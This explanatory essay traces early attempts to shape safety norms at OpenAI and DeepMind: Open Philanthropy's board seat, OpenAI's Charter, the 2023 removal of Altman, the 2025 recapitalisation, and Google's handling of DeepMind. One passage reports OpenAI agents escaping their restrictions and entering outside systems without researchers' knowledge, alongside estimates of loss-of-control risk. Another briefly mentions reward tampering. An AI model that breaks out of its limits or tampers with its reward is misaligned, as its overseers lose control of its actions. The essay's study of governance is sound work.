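# Early efforts to build safety norms inside AI labs, and which norms lasted

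## What early engagement with AI labs was meant to achieve

From about 2014, a few funders, company founders and researchers tried to influence how the companies building advanced artificial intelligence (AI), known in the field as labs, would handle its dangers. They hoped that careful habits formed early would last once AI became powerful and profitable. At the time, the labs were research groups with little or nothing to sell.

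The effort centred on two labs, DeepMind and OpenAI. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in November 2010 to create general-purpose AI. One early investor was Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had worked on Skype and who also helped found two institutes that study threats to humanity's survival. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, reportedly for between $400 million and $650 million. In April 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, another of its AI research groups, to form Google DeepMind, which had about 6,000 staff by 2025. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, with $1 billion in commitments from funders. It now operates as a commercial company, still controlled by a nonprofit foundation. Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI Foundation* values the foundation's 26% stake at about $130 billion.

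The people who worried about advanced AI formed a small circle. Most of their organisations had links to effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with money and careers. One was the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, where Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, worked. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a San Francisco grant-maker with ties to the same movement, made AI risk a priority in 2016.

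### What a norm is, and when one lasts

A norm is a shared expectation about how a lab behaves, whether or not anyone has written it down. Members of the lab feel bound by it and criticise each other for breaking it. This criticism separates a norm from a habit. If most people at a lab habitually eat lunch at one o'clock, a colleague who eats at two has done nothing wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes the theory of Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood, who treat this accountability as the distinctive feature of norms. *The Force of Norms?* summarises a similar view held by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, that people who share a standard also accept criticism based on it as legitimate.

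A written policy differs from a norm because managers can adopt it and later withdraw it, and staff can ignore it even after it is published. A law comes from outside the lab, and courts or regulators enforce it whatever the staff think. For example, a lab might have a rule that every model must pass certain tests before release. The rule is also a norm if engineers protest when leaders skip the tests, and the leaders feel they owe them an answer. If nobody inside objects, the rule is only a policy. A norm like this may also exist without a written document.

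Norms are also harder to create on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them as the unplanned result of people's interactions, and cites Ryan Muldoon's argument that nobody can simply amend a norm as one amends a law or an institutional rule. Funders and founders who wanted to establish norms in a lab were therefore trying to plan something that mostly develops unplanned. Under Cristina Bicchieri's theory, which the same entry describes, people follow a norm only if they expect others to follow it and believe that others think they should. A few visible breaches can change those expectations for everyone, which may be why old patterns of behaviour often end abruptly.

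A lasting norm has three marks:

- it outlives its first advocates;
- people follow it when doing so costs something;
- it holds when rivals drop it.

The first mark has recently become a practical matter at DeepMind. In August 2026 Hassabis stopped running the lab to become chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to eNCA's *Google-parent Alphabet shakes up AI division* (2026). *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the change came during a restructuring that followed model delays and a series of prominent departures.

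The second mark concerns commercial pressure on a lab's decisions from revenue, investors, customers and rivals' releases. A lab that delays a product for safety testing while a competitor sells one loses revenue by keeping its norm. The third mark is probably the hardest to meet, if Bicchieri is right that compliance depends on what people expect of others. Staff who see a rival abandon a precaution may conclude that keeping it only puts their own lab behind.

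A single breach does not prove that a norm has gone. In *Why norms rarely die*, a study of norms between states, Percy and Sandholtz (2022) reject the idea that compliance is the best measure of whether a norm is under challenge. Reactions to a breach are also evidence, since an apology or a resignation suggests that some people still feel bound by the norm. But a lab is a business with competitors, and if its staff break a norm every time money is at stake, the norm has failed the second mark, even if they sincerely regret it.

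### Karnofsky's case for acting early

In a May 2016 post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, explained why AI would be a major priority for the organization that year. Open Philanthropy would mainly commit senior staff time, which was scarcer than money, and few projects were ready to fund. Karnofsky judged the cause, as Open Philanthropy judged every cause, by how important and neglected it was and how likely work on it was to help.

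The case for the work's importance rested on the prospect of transformative AI, Open Philanthropy's term for AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A companion post, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), gave two examples of AI that would qualify. The first was AI that could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, unaided and at a cost similar to that of human workers. The second was AI that could do all the work of human scientists in developing some other world-changing technology.

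Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would support that figure, and highly confident that it would support at least 1%. Surveys of experts also supported his estimate, but he gave them little weight because the respondents seemed to have answered off the cuff. He relied more on long discussions with three friends who were AI researchers: Dario Amodei (later a co-founder of the lab Anthropic), Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. With three other early-career researchers, they listed the kinds of reasoning that AI could not yet reproduce. The list did not look especially long, and no item on it clearly required decades of trial and error. They collectively put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more.

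Karnofsky's forecast has held up reasonably well, although it rested on the views of only six junior researchers, half of them the funder's friends. Karnofsky acknowledged that his advisers were not a representative sample. In an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Toby Ord gave 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, two years after the end of Karnofsky's window. Ord's threshold is somewhat different (AI that could take over the world, or at least double the pace of science), but a timeline that Open Philanthropy considered unlikely, though worth preparing for, is now close to the middle of his range.

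Karnofsky worried most that people might misuse a very powerful technology, or that its makers might lose control of systems that pursued the wrong goals. He also wrote that institutions racing to deploy powerful AI might take too few precautions, which is the closest the post comes to discussing how labs behave. He thought government regulation at that stage would probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive. Without it, much would depend on what AI developers expected of themselves, though he did not draw that conclusion.

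He considered the risks neglected because only a few organisations worked on them, and their staff included few people experienced in mainstream AI research. He knew of only one similarly large private funder, Elon Musk, whose effort was going into OpenAI. His biggest doubt had long been whether early work could help. He changed his mind partly because conversations with researchers had turned up technical problems that people could start on at once, such as how to stop a system from tampering with its reward signal.

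He also thought the task suited philanthropy, because a foundation can support a growing field steadily for many years without needing quick results. Twenty years was therefore an urgent deadline for such a funder. The main near-term aim was to get more people, especially those with technical training, thinking about the risks, which would be worthwhile even if the first projects came to nothing. Daniel Dewey, who ran the programme, later compared two worlds in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017). In one, transformative AI arrives by surprise and hardly anyone has spent a career on its risks. In the other, professionals have worked on the risks for some time and criticised each other's ideas. He thought good outcomes were much more likely in the second.

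Karnofsky thought it would be easy to do harm while trying to do good, and he saw regular contact with leading AI researchers as one of the best safeguards. Loud warnings could feed inaccurate press coverage, which could lead to bad regulation and, in turn, make researchers hostile to the whole subject. Funding lines of research that leading scientists considered foolish could discredit the rest.

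He and his colleagues therefore sought criticism. They requested 35 conversations with AI researchers they did not know well, made a particular effort to find sceptics, and had held 25 by the time of the post. About three-quarters were with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private labs. The team met fewer strong sceptics than it had expected and became slightly more confident. This is modest support, because most participants had not thought much about the risks, and a few prominent researchers whom the team suspected of being highly sceptical declined to talk.

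Karnofsky listed other reservations. His closest advisers and the effective altruism community might be reinforcing his views in what he called an "echo chamber". Planning for a distant and poorly understood technology might be futile. Catastrophic accidents might prove fairly easy to prevent. And several well-funded labs had already shown interest in reducing the risks, so they might do everything needed without help. This last possibility makes it harder to credit early funders with a lab's later good behaviour.

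The 2016 post is about building a field, knowing the right people and training more of them, and contains no plan for changing a lab from the inside. Influence within a lab became an explicit goal only in March 2017, in Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support*, which announced a grant that came with a board seat. It named OpenAI and DeepMind as the labs that best fitted its criteria for close involvement. In an interview quoted in *What did AI safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs*, Karnofsky later said that the seat allowed his organisation to help with OpenAI's governance "at a crucial early time in their development".

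### Whether an early start helps

David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described the general problem in 1980 as a "dilemma of control". He argued that nobody can foresee a technology's social consequences early in its life, and that by the time the harm is visible, society may depend on the technology too heavily to control it easily, because it has become part of the "economics and social fabric" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018).

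The second half of the dilemma is a reason to start early. A few dozen researchers can agree on how to work in a few conversations, and newcomers tend to learn the group's customs as part of the job. Philosophers and economists who study norms have suggested that norms of cooperation emerge in close-knit groups, where people deal with each other repeatedly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such norms often spread well beyond the group that began them. A lab without customers also has no revenue to lose by holding back a result, and no shareholders to object.

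In a July 2014 essay, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord argued that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what would help, a problem he called nearsightedness. He thought specific research done too soon could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work that sets a direction or brings in more people could be worth ten times as much if it came early. He also favoured resources that could serve many purposes, such as political influence and committed supporters, over preparations for one particular scenario. By this reasoning, it is better to start by gaining an ally on a lab's board or research staff than by writing a detailed rule about products that do not yet exist. However, allies can leave or change their minds, and Ord warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its core values.

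Evidence from other young companies is mixed. *Inertia and Change in the Early Years* (Hannan, Burton and Baron, 1996) compared how the founders of 100 young technology firms thought people should be employed with what happened afterwards. The "star" model, which relies on recruiting exceptional people, and the "commitment" model, which relies on loyalty and a sense of belonging, both strongly affected the early course of the firms that adopted them. Yet both were less stable than more conventional models, and companies that began with them were more likely to replace the founding chief executive with an outsider and to go public. The study concerned employment, and safety norms may behave differently, but a research lab whose members join for its mission resembles these two models more than it resembles a factory.

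The most serious doubt about early engagement is that it formed habits before anything tested them. In 2016 a lab could promise to put safety before speed without delaying a product or disappointing an investor, and its staff could believe the promise without learning whether the lab would keep it under pressure. Good conduct in those years is therefore weak evidence of a norm. Early engagement could still have mattered if it left the lab with some check on its decisions once caution conflicted with commercial goals, such as a director with a vote, a contract, or enough colleagues who would object.

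Those who tried to build norms early worked through several channels:

- a funder's seat on the board and a nonprofit structure, at OpenAI;
- conditions that DeepMind's founders set for joining Google;
- safety research, and safety teams whose main job is to study or reduce the risks of a lab's systems;
- understandings about what to publish and what to withhold;
- the staff pipeline, meaning the fellowships, training programmes and career advice that bring people concerned about AI risk into labs.

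Written safety thresholds, testing before release and staff's freedom to object openly also became important as the labs began to sell products.

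## The funder's board seat and the nonprofit structure at OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, and Holden Karnofsky joined the lab's board as part of the arrangement. A director can question the chief executive, ask to see plans early and vote on who runs the organisation. The seat therefore gave the funder more influence than research grants or advice could.

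### The terms of the grant

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed a broader arrangement in which it would give $10 million a year for three years as general support, and Karnofsky and one other director would jointly oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy took no shares. It expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI, and said the case for the grant depended on that partnership.

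Karnofsky planned to visit the office about once a week for all-staff and other meetings. He expected to argue for three things:

- research on alignment (getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend), as far as there was promising work to do;
- intensive analysis of the policy problems that AI might raise in future;
- high-quality basic research.

None of these would have required OpenAI to slow down or withhold anything. Open Philanthropy also announced no rules the lab had to follow in return for the money, so Karnofsky's influence depended on persuasion and his single board vote.

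When OpenAI launched, it stressed spreading AI as widely as possible. Open Philanthropy thought this might be right, but could also imagine labs needing to keep some breakthroughs secure to prevent misuse or accidents. By 2017 OpenAI had said it expected to create formal processes for keeping technology private on safety grounds. Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement with OpenAI, though it expected some to appear later.

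It also explained why the grant was so much larger than the funder's other grants in the field. If transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any group that worked only on reducing risk. Planning more than ten years ahead was very hard, so a close relationship with a leading lab seemed more useful than a bet on one line of research. This reasoning resembles Ord's argument for resources that can serve many purposes.

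Open Philanthropy disclosed several personal ties to OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties probably helped Karnofsky understand the lab, but they also made his organisation a less detached judge of it.

### What Karnofsky's seat achieved

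Open Philanthropy planned to ask later whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did or to the funder's own thinking, whether OpenAI was still one of the few leading labs, and how far OpenAI's leaders agreed with Open Philanthropy about the risks. It planned an informal review each year and a deeper one after three years, before any decision on renewal.

OpenAI remained a leading lab, so Open Philanthropy had picked an organisation worth influencing. The partnership's effect on OpenAI is much harder to establish. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who is Open Philanthropy's main funder, later wrote that Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging the other leaders to spend time on them. Moskovitz gave no example of a decision that changed as a result, and said he was unsure what he could legally share. He also noted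 that one director's effect is generally hard to show.

Some of the safety work Karnofsky wanted was already under way at OpenAI when he joined the board. Christiano was working there before the grant, and the lab had sought money for safety research before anyone offered it a board member. Karnofsky may have helped this work grow or protected it from cuts.

The evidence points to a growing rift with OpenAI's leaders. Willison's *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding* quotes New York Times reporting that a senior scientist and other researchers went to the board in 2021 to try to push out Sam Altman, the chief executive. They failed, left, and formed Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main rivals. Dario Amodei led the new company, and Daniela Amodei, by then Karnofsky's wife, helped start it.

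Karnofsky resigned from OpenAI's board in autumn 2021 over a potential conflict of interest, because his wife was helping to run a competitor, Anthropic, according to Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*. Loeber found no announcement and could not determine the exact date, but OpenAI removed Karnofsky's name from the list of directors on its website between October and November. Tax filings in ProPublica's *Openai Inc* list him as a director in every year from 2017 to 2021, so he stayed for more than a year after the three years of funding would have ended. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic later hired him. In a biographical disclosure, the Carnegie Endowment notes that he has financial exposure to both companies through his wife.

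Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University, had joined the board on 8 September 2021 (OpenAI, 2021). Loeber infers that Karnofsky chose her to replace him. In a reply beneath the timeline, a reader argues that the original arrangement covered only three years and that Karnofsky could at most have nominated her. If so, Open Philanthropy no longer had its own seat by 2021, and Toner could stay on the board only as long as the other directors accepted her.

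### How the funder's leverage faded

The grant's first-year payment of $10 million equalled about 35% of the $28.7 million that OpenAI's nonprofit spent in 2017, according to ProPublica. In 2018 the nonprofit spent $51.5 million, and a year's payment equalled about 19% of that.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, a hundred times Open Philanthropy's annual contribution of $10 million. Investors later valued OpenAI at $157 billion, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, reported a valuation of about $800 billion by April 2026. At either valuation, $10 million would have bought a very small share of the company.

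| Compared with | Amount | $10 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's spending, 2017 | $28.7 million | 35% |
| OpenAI's spending, 2018 | $51.5 million | 19% |
| Microsoft's investment, 2019 | $1 billion | 1% |
| OpenAI's valuation, October 2024 | $157 billion | 0.006% |
| OpenAI's valuation, April 2026 | about $800 billion | 0.001% |

In 2017, losing Open Philanthropy's money would have forced OpenAI to cut its plans or quickly find another donor. By the end of the grant, the loss would have made little difference. Open Philanthropy had not wanted OpenAI to depend on it. It generally avoided supplying too much of a grantee's budget because it might then be blamed for the grantee's actions, and it was comfortable with this grant partly because OpenAI had other donors. This protected Open Philanthropy's reputation, but it also meant that threatening to withdraw the money would not have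 given it much influence over OpenAI for long.

The funder's money would matter less as OpenAI grew, but its board seat would still carry a vote, so the seat should have given it influence for longer. How much influence depended on who held the seat, who the other directors were, and whether the board could control the business in practice.

### Hoffman's objection

Soon after the announcement, Benjamin Ross Hoffman argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017) that Open Philanthropy was really exchanging its reputation for the seat. The $30 million grant was only 3% of the $1 billion OpenAI had in pledges, so Hoffman reasoned that OpenAI must be getting something other than money, most obviously Open Philanthropy's public support for it as a safety project. By his count, the grant exceeded all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He worried that donors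 a year or so later would see the grant and conclude that the people who knew most about AI risk approved of OpenAI.

In the comments, a friend of someone who was a key link between the two organisations asked what evidence there was that OpenAI needed anyone's approval, given that it had famous founders, ample funding and all the talent it wanted. She suggested more innocent explanations, such as that OpenAI might have been willing to give Karnofsky a seat for nothing, and charged for it only to make it easier to refuse other groups. She later said that she had invented these scenarios and had no inside information. Another commenter pointed out that pledges are not cash, so $30 million might matter more than it seemed.

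Hoffman answered that the grant was still a problem, because a small one would mostly give OpenAI an endorsement and a large one would help expand a lab he believed was making AI more dangerous.

The tax filings favour the commenter who doubted the pledges. OpenAI's nonprofit reported total revenue of about $129 million from 2016 to 2019, far below $1 billion, so Hoffman was wrong to treat $10 million a year as a token payment. That leaves the other half of his argument, which Moskovitz later addressed from much closer to the decision. After rereading messages from 2016 and talking to Karnofsky, he concluded that without the grant OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so brought forward its 2019 fundraising and its move to a for-profit structure. Alternatively, its first donors might have given more. He put the chance that OpenAI would never have started at effectively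 zero. (Whether engagement of this kind sped up the race between labs is a wider question.)

Moskovitz also rejected the idea that OpenAI had sold the seat reluctantly. He wrote that young companies routinely give board seats to major investors, and that Altman's offer had been closer to a friendly invitation that Open Philanthropy was free to decline. This is some evidence that OpenAI was not deliberately trading the seat for an endorsement, although it comes from the grant's main funder. It does not fully answer Hoffman, because outsiders could read the grant as an endorsement even if Altman had not offered the seat to get one, and nobody in the exchange measured how many people did.

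### The Charter and its promise to stop competing

OpenAI published its Charter in 2018, about a year after Karnofsky joined the board. The Charter describes OpenAI's mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It also states that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". OpenAI drew on feedback from many people inside and outside the lab to write it. Karnofsky may have been among them, but no public source attributes a particular clause to him.

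In the most unusual clause, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development might become a race that left no time for adequate precautions. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

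Suppose a careful rival has a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and OpenAI is close behind. If OpenAI keeps racing, the rival may cut its safety testing to stay ahead. If OpenAI stops competing and helps, the rival can take longer. The promise was therefore designed for the situation in which OpenAI would lose the most by keeping it, after spending years and a great deal of money on a race it might still win.

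But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival shared its values, took safety seriously and was close enough to success. A company has strong reasons to conclude that its competitors fail all three tests. The Charter also committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI, on the grounds that advocacy alone would not be enough to influence the outcome. A lab working to stay there will rarely believe that a rival is about to beat it.

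By 2026 the conditions looked much more likely to be met. Anthropic, run by former OpenAI staff who had left over disagreements with its leadership, had a valuation similar to OpenAI's, and OpenAI had predicted that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. The two companies kept competing. Desmarais describes how Anthropic refused to give the US government unfettered military access to its models, and OpenAI then signed its own deal with the Department of War on 28 February. OpenAI has never announced that any rival met the conditions.

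That April, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five new principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It did not repeat the promise. Altman expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. This may be more realistic than expecting one company to surrender to another, but it commits OpenAI to less, because OpenAI need not stop unless it judges that such a period has come. In June, OpenAI (2026) said the five principles guide its work and its public policy.

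The promise to assist a rival never became a lasting norm in the sense used here. It stayed published for years while following it required no sacrifice, but OpenAI's leaders stopped repeating it once rivals became a serious threat.

### A charity in control of a company

In 2017, Altman said that OpenAI was a nonprofit because "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders". Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* later quoted this remark against him. ABC News found that OpenAI had also told the US tax authority, when it applied for charitable status, that it had no plans for joint ventures with for-profit partners.

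Donations could not pay for the computing power that OpenAI wanted. In 2019 it created OpenAI LP, which could take investment and which it called a "capped-profit" company. TechCrunch quoted OpenAI as saying that it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff, and that no existing legal structure suited both its mission and its need for capital.

OpenAI limited the first investors' returns to 100 times what they put in. Someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The cap would reduce investors' returns only if OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable, and TechCrunch called it understandable that some people thought returns were limited in name only.

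The rules about control mattered more for safety. The nonprofit's board governed the company, and only a minority of directors could own a stake in it at any one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed OpenAI's later restructuring, notes that the operating agreement also put the mission and the Charter ahead of any obligation to make a profit. On paper, an outside director such as Karnofsky had more power after 2019 than before, because he now helped govern a business with billions of dollars at stake.

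The charity became very small compared with the company it controlled. According to ProPublica, its spending fell from $51.5 million in 2018 to about $1.4 million in 2021, when its own revenue was $11,728. The company had the staff, computers and customers. The charity's directors could legally dismiss the company's chief executive, but they depended on him and his colleagues for information, and would need the staff to accept their decision.

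### The failed removal of Altman

The board had as many as nine members before three left in 2023. Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, stepped down in January, Shivon Zilis in March and Will Hurd in July. That left six members, so four votes were enough for a majority. The six could not agree on replacements, according to the New York Times reporting that Willison quotes.

On 17 November 2023, Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, removed Altman as chief executive and as a director. They also removed Greg Brockman, another co-founder, from the board. Their statement said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", as quoted in Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*. They did not explain in detail what he had done. Most employees threatened to leave, Sutskever changed his mind, and Altman returned as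 chief executive within days. Toner and McCauley lost their seats. Fortune (2023) reported that the initial replacement board was Bret Taylor, Lawrence Summers and D'Angelo.

People still disagree about how much safety had to do with the removal. Sutskever told staff it was necessary to make sure OpenAI built AGI that benefits humanity, which some of them took to mean that the company was moving too fast. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, said safety was not the reason and blamed a breakdown in communication. On leaving the board, Toner (2023) wrote that the decision was about "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company" and that the directors had not wanted to slow OpenAI's work.

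The following year, Toner accused Altman of withholding information from the board for years and in some cases lying to it, and said the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter (Fortune, 2024). She also said Altman had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well these worked. OpenAI rejected this account in a statement reported in ITPro's *Former OpenAI exec claims ‘toxic atmosphere’ and ‘outright lying’ prompted Altman coup*, citing a later review which had concluded that the decision to remove Altman was not driven by concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development.

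Toner's two statements are consistent. A board that doesn't want to slow a company down may still be unable to check its safety work, because it doesn't trust what the chief executive tells it. Her account also suggests how much the job of a director had changed. In 2017 Karnofsky planned to be in the office every week, and the lab was small enough for him to hear about most projects. If Toner is right, the directors later learned about the company's most important product at the same time as the public.

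Loeber thought Toner's and McCauley's votes were too predictable for a board of six, because both advised the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that Open Philanthropy had largely funded. Open Philanthropy also had links to Anthropic. Loeber saw a conflict of interest in the two directors' positions, though a safety funder might see them as sympathetic directors. He also saw a conflict in D'Angelo's position, because D'Angelo was building an AI chat product that partly competed with OpenAI.

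The crisis was the early effort's clearest test of formal control, which failed. The directors used the legal power that the nonprofit structure gave them, but few employees seem to have felt that the board was entitled to their support, particularly when it would not explain itself. Many also had money at stake in the company's success. If the staff had shared an expectation that the board could dismiss a chief executive it did not trust, the directors might have had time to find a successor. Without that expectation, the people who broke with the board had little reason to fear criticism from their colleagues.

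### The 2025 recapitalisation

OpenAI then tried to change its structure. Critics feared the plan would end the nonprofit's control, and Not For Private Gain asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop it. These officials oversee charities in their states, and either could have blocked the restructuring, according to Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*. After discussions with both, Taylor, the nonprofit's board chair, announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Obsolete questioned what "control" would mean in practice and whether the profit caps would survive.

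OpenAI completed the recapitalisation in October 2025. The business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls it and holds a 26% stake. The two attorneys general had reviewed the plans over a year, and OpenAI made commitments to them about how it would govern itself. The OpenAI Foundation credits their involvement with strengthening its governance.

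The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Carnegie Mellon University professor Zico Kolter, oversees safety and security practices across all of OpenAI, including the company. Сизов (2026) reported in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* that the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model. This power is more specific than Karnofsky's in 2017, when he and another director had a general duty to oversee safety but no announced right to stop a release.

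The mission statement, however, has become less explicit about safety. In its filings for 2016 and 2017, OpenAI said it wanted to help the world build safe AI and was free from the need to make a financial return. Fortune (2026) compared the statements over the years and quoted Alnoor Ebrahim, a management scholar, who noted that neither the Foundation's current mission nor the company's explicitly mentions safety. He thought this would make it hard to hold either board accountable for safety. The committee's members have a formal duty to oversee safety regardless of the mission statement, which partly addresses his concern. But they still have to be willing to use their power against a release the company wants.

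Directors' pay has also become more conventional. ProPublica lists no pay for Karnofsky, Toner or McCauley in any year. In 2024, organisations related to the nonprofit paid several outside directors $140,000 each and paid Kolter about $53,000. Such payments are normal for company boards and may buy more of a director's time, but they also give directors income they could lose.

### Christiano's appointment

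In September 2026, Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of which outputs are better. He then founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and later worked for the US government on testing advanced models.

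He is only a non-voting observer on the board of the company, OpenAI Group PBC. He also remains a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI models. There he will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations, including those of other companies' models. The recusals do not limit his work for the Foundation.

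Christiano joined the board after several incidents in which OpenAI's agents had escaped their restrictions and got into outside computer systems without the researchers' knowledge. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three, while stressing that these were subjective beliefs. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He argued that labs could do a good deal on their own, including slowing development where necessary, but that an acceptable level of safety would also require coordination within and between countries.

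Christiano's appointment shows how long the connections of 2017 have lasted. He advised Open Philanthropy when it made the grant and shared a house with the man who took the seat. But OpenAI's current leaders chose him nine years later, when they had no Open Philanthropy funding to lose. They may have wanted his expertise, his credibility with worried researchers and officials, or both. Hoffman's objection to the original grant applies here too, since a respected critic on the board can reassure outsiders whether or not he changes anything. Christiano seems to have anticipated this, writing that his decision to join neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge every AI developer by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

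## DeepMind's conditions for joining Google: a safety board and no weapons

When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, the founders tried to use the terms of sale to keep their lab cautious under its new owner. They asked for outside oversight of the AI they hoped to build, and for a promise that nobody would use it for weapons or surveillance. Their bargaining position was probably strongest then, because Google wanted DeepMind and they could still refuse to sell.

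Most of what is publicly known about the private talks comes from people who took part. The main account of the talks on oversight is Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, a book about Hassabis and DeepMind that Colossus excerpted in March 2026. Google has not published the acquisition agreement, so the main source for the weapons promise is Hassabis.

### The safety board that met once

According to Mallaby, DeepMind's safety board met only once, in August 2015, at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Musk was a natural choice as an overseer because he had invested in DeepMind before the sale and had warned publicly about AI. But that December he helped launch a competitor, OpenAI, partly because he did not want Google alone to control the most advanced AI. A safety board has to see a lab's plans early to judge whether the lab is being careful, and Google could hardly show its plans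 to someone funding a rival.

Conflicts of this kind were hard to avoid in such a small field. People who knew enough about advanced AI to oversee a lab, and worried enough to want to, often had investments, friends or relatives at another lab. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021 because of a similar conflict.

### Project Mario

The founders then sought a stronger arrangement. In talks with Google known as Project Mario, they tried to make DeepMind a partly independent company with its own governing board. Under one proposal, the board would have three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents.

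If such a board decided by simple majority, a decision would need five votes. DeepMind's three members would need the votes of at least two independents to defeat Alphabet, and vice versa. The independents would therefore settle any dispute in which the lab and its owner each voted as a block. Much would depend on who chose them and whether they had outside interests, as Musk did.

In 2016 the talks produced a term sheet, a short and usually non-binding outline of a deal that is written before the contract. The term sheet never led to an independent DeepMind.

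The founders also planned to raise $5 billion of outside money, about 8 to 12 times what Google had reportedly paid for the company. Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn founder, pledged $1 billion. The money would have given them more bargaining power because they could have offered their colleagues jobs elsewhere. Without it, their main threat was to resign, which would have left Google with the lab's research, its computers and probably most of its staff. But Google owned DeepMind, so they could not buy the lab's independence unless Google agreed.

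Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, would not agree, and the talks ended in 2021. Google's reasons for refusing had probably grown stronger during the talks. In 2014 it had bought a research group with almost nothing to sell, but by 2021 DeepMind was one of the world's leading AI labs. The founders were asking Google to give up control of something much more valuable, and they had less to offer in return.

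### Hassabis's case for personal trust

Hassabis came to believe that good relations with Google's leaders would do more for safety than a binding structure. He told his biographer that he had first "wanted to ensure safety in a way that would be trustless", meaning that it would not depend on the goodwill of whoever was in charge. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, quotes the remark in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* and adds that Hassabis decided to focus on "creating real trust" instead. Hassabis wanted to be one of the people making the decisions when a safety issue came up.

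There is a reasonable case for this view, since members of an outside board know mostly what managers choose to tell them, while the head of a lab can spot a problem early and has the owner's attention. Hassabis also doubted that a governance board would do the right thing in a crisis. OpenAI's nonprofit board had the kind of formal power that DeepMind's founders had wanted, and when it used that power to fire Altman, he was reinstated within days. However, its directors did act in the crisis, and they failed because the staff would not follow them. Personal trust between a lab's head and its owner would not solve that problem either.

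Outsiders cannot tell whether relying on trust is working, because they do not hear the private conversations or learn which projects a trusted insider stopped. The protection may also end when that person leaves or changes their mind. Hassabis stopped running DeepMind in August 2026, and his successors did not automatically inherit his standing with Google's leaders. He also reached his view after Google had refused the alternative, so he may have favored trust partly because he could not get what he had first wanted.

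Google's record on weapons offers the best available test of his approach, because DeepMind's founders had said in advance what they would not accept.

### From a broad promise to a balancing test

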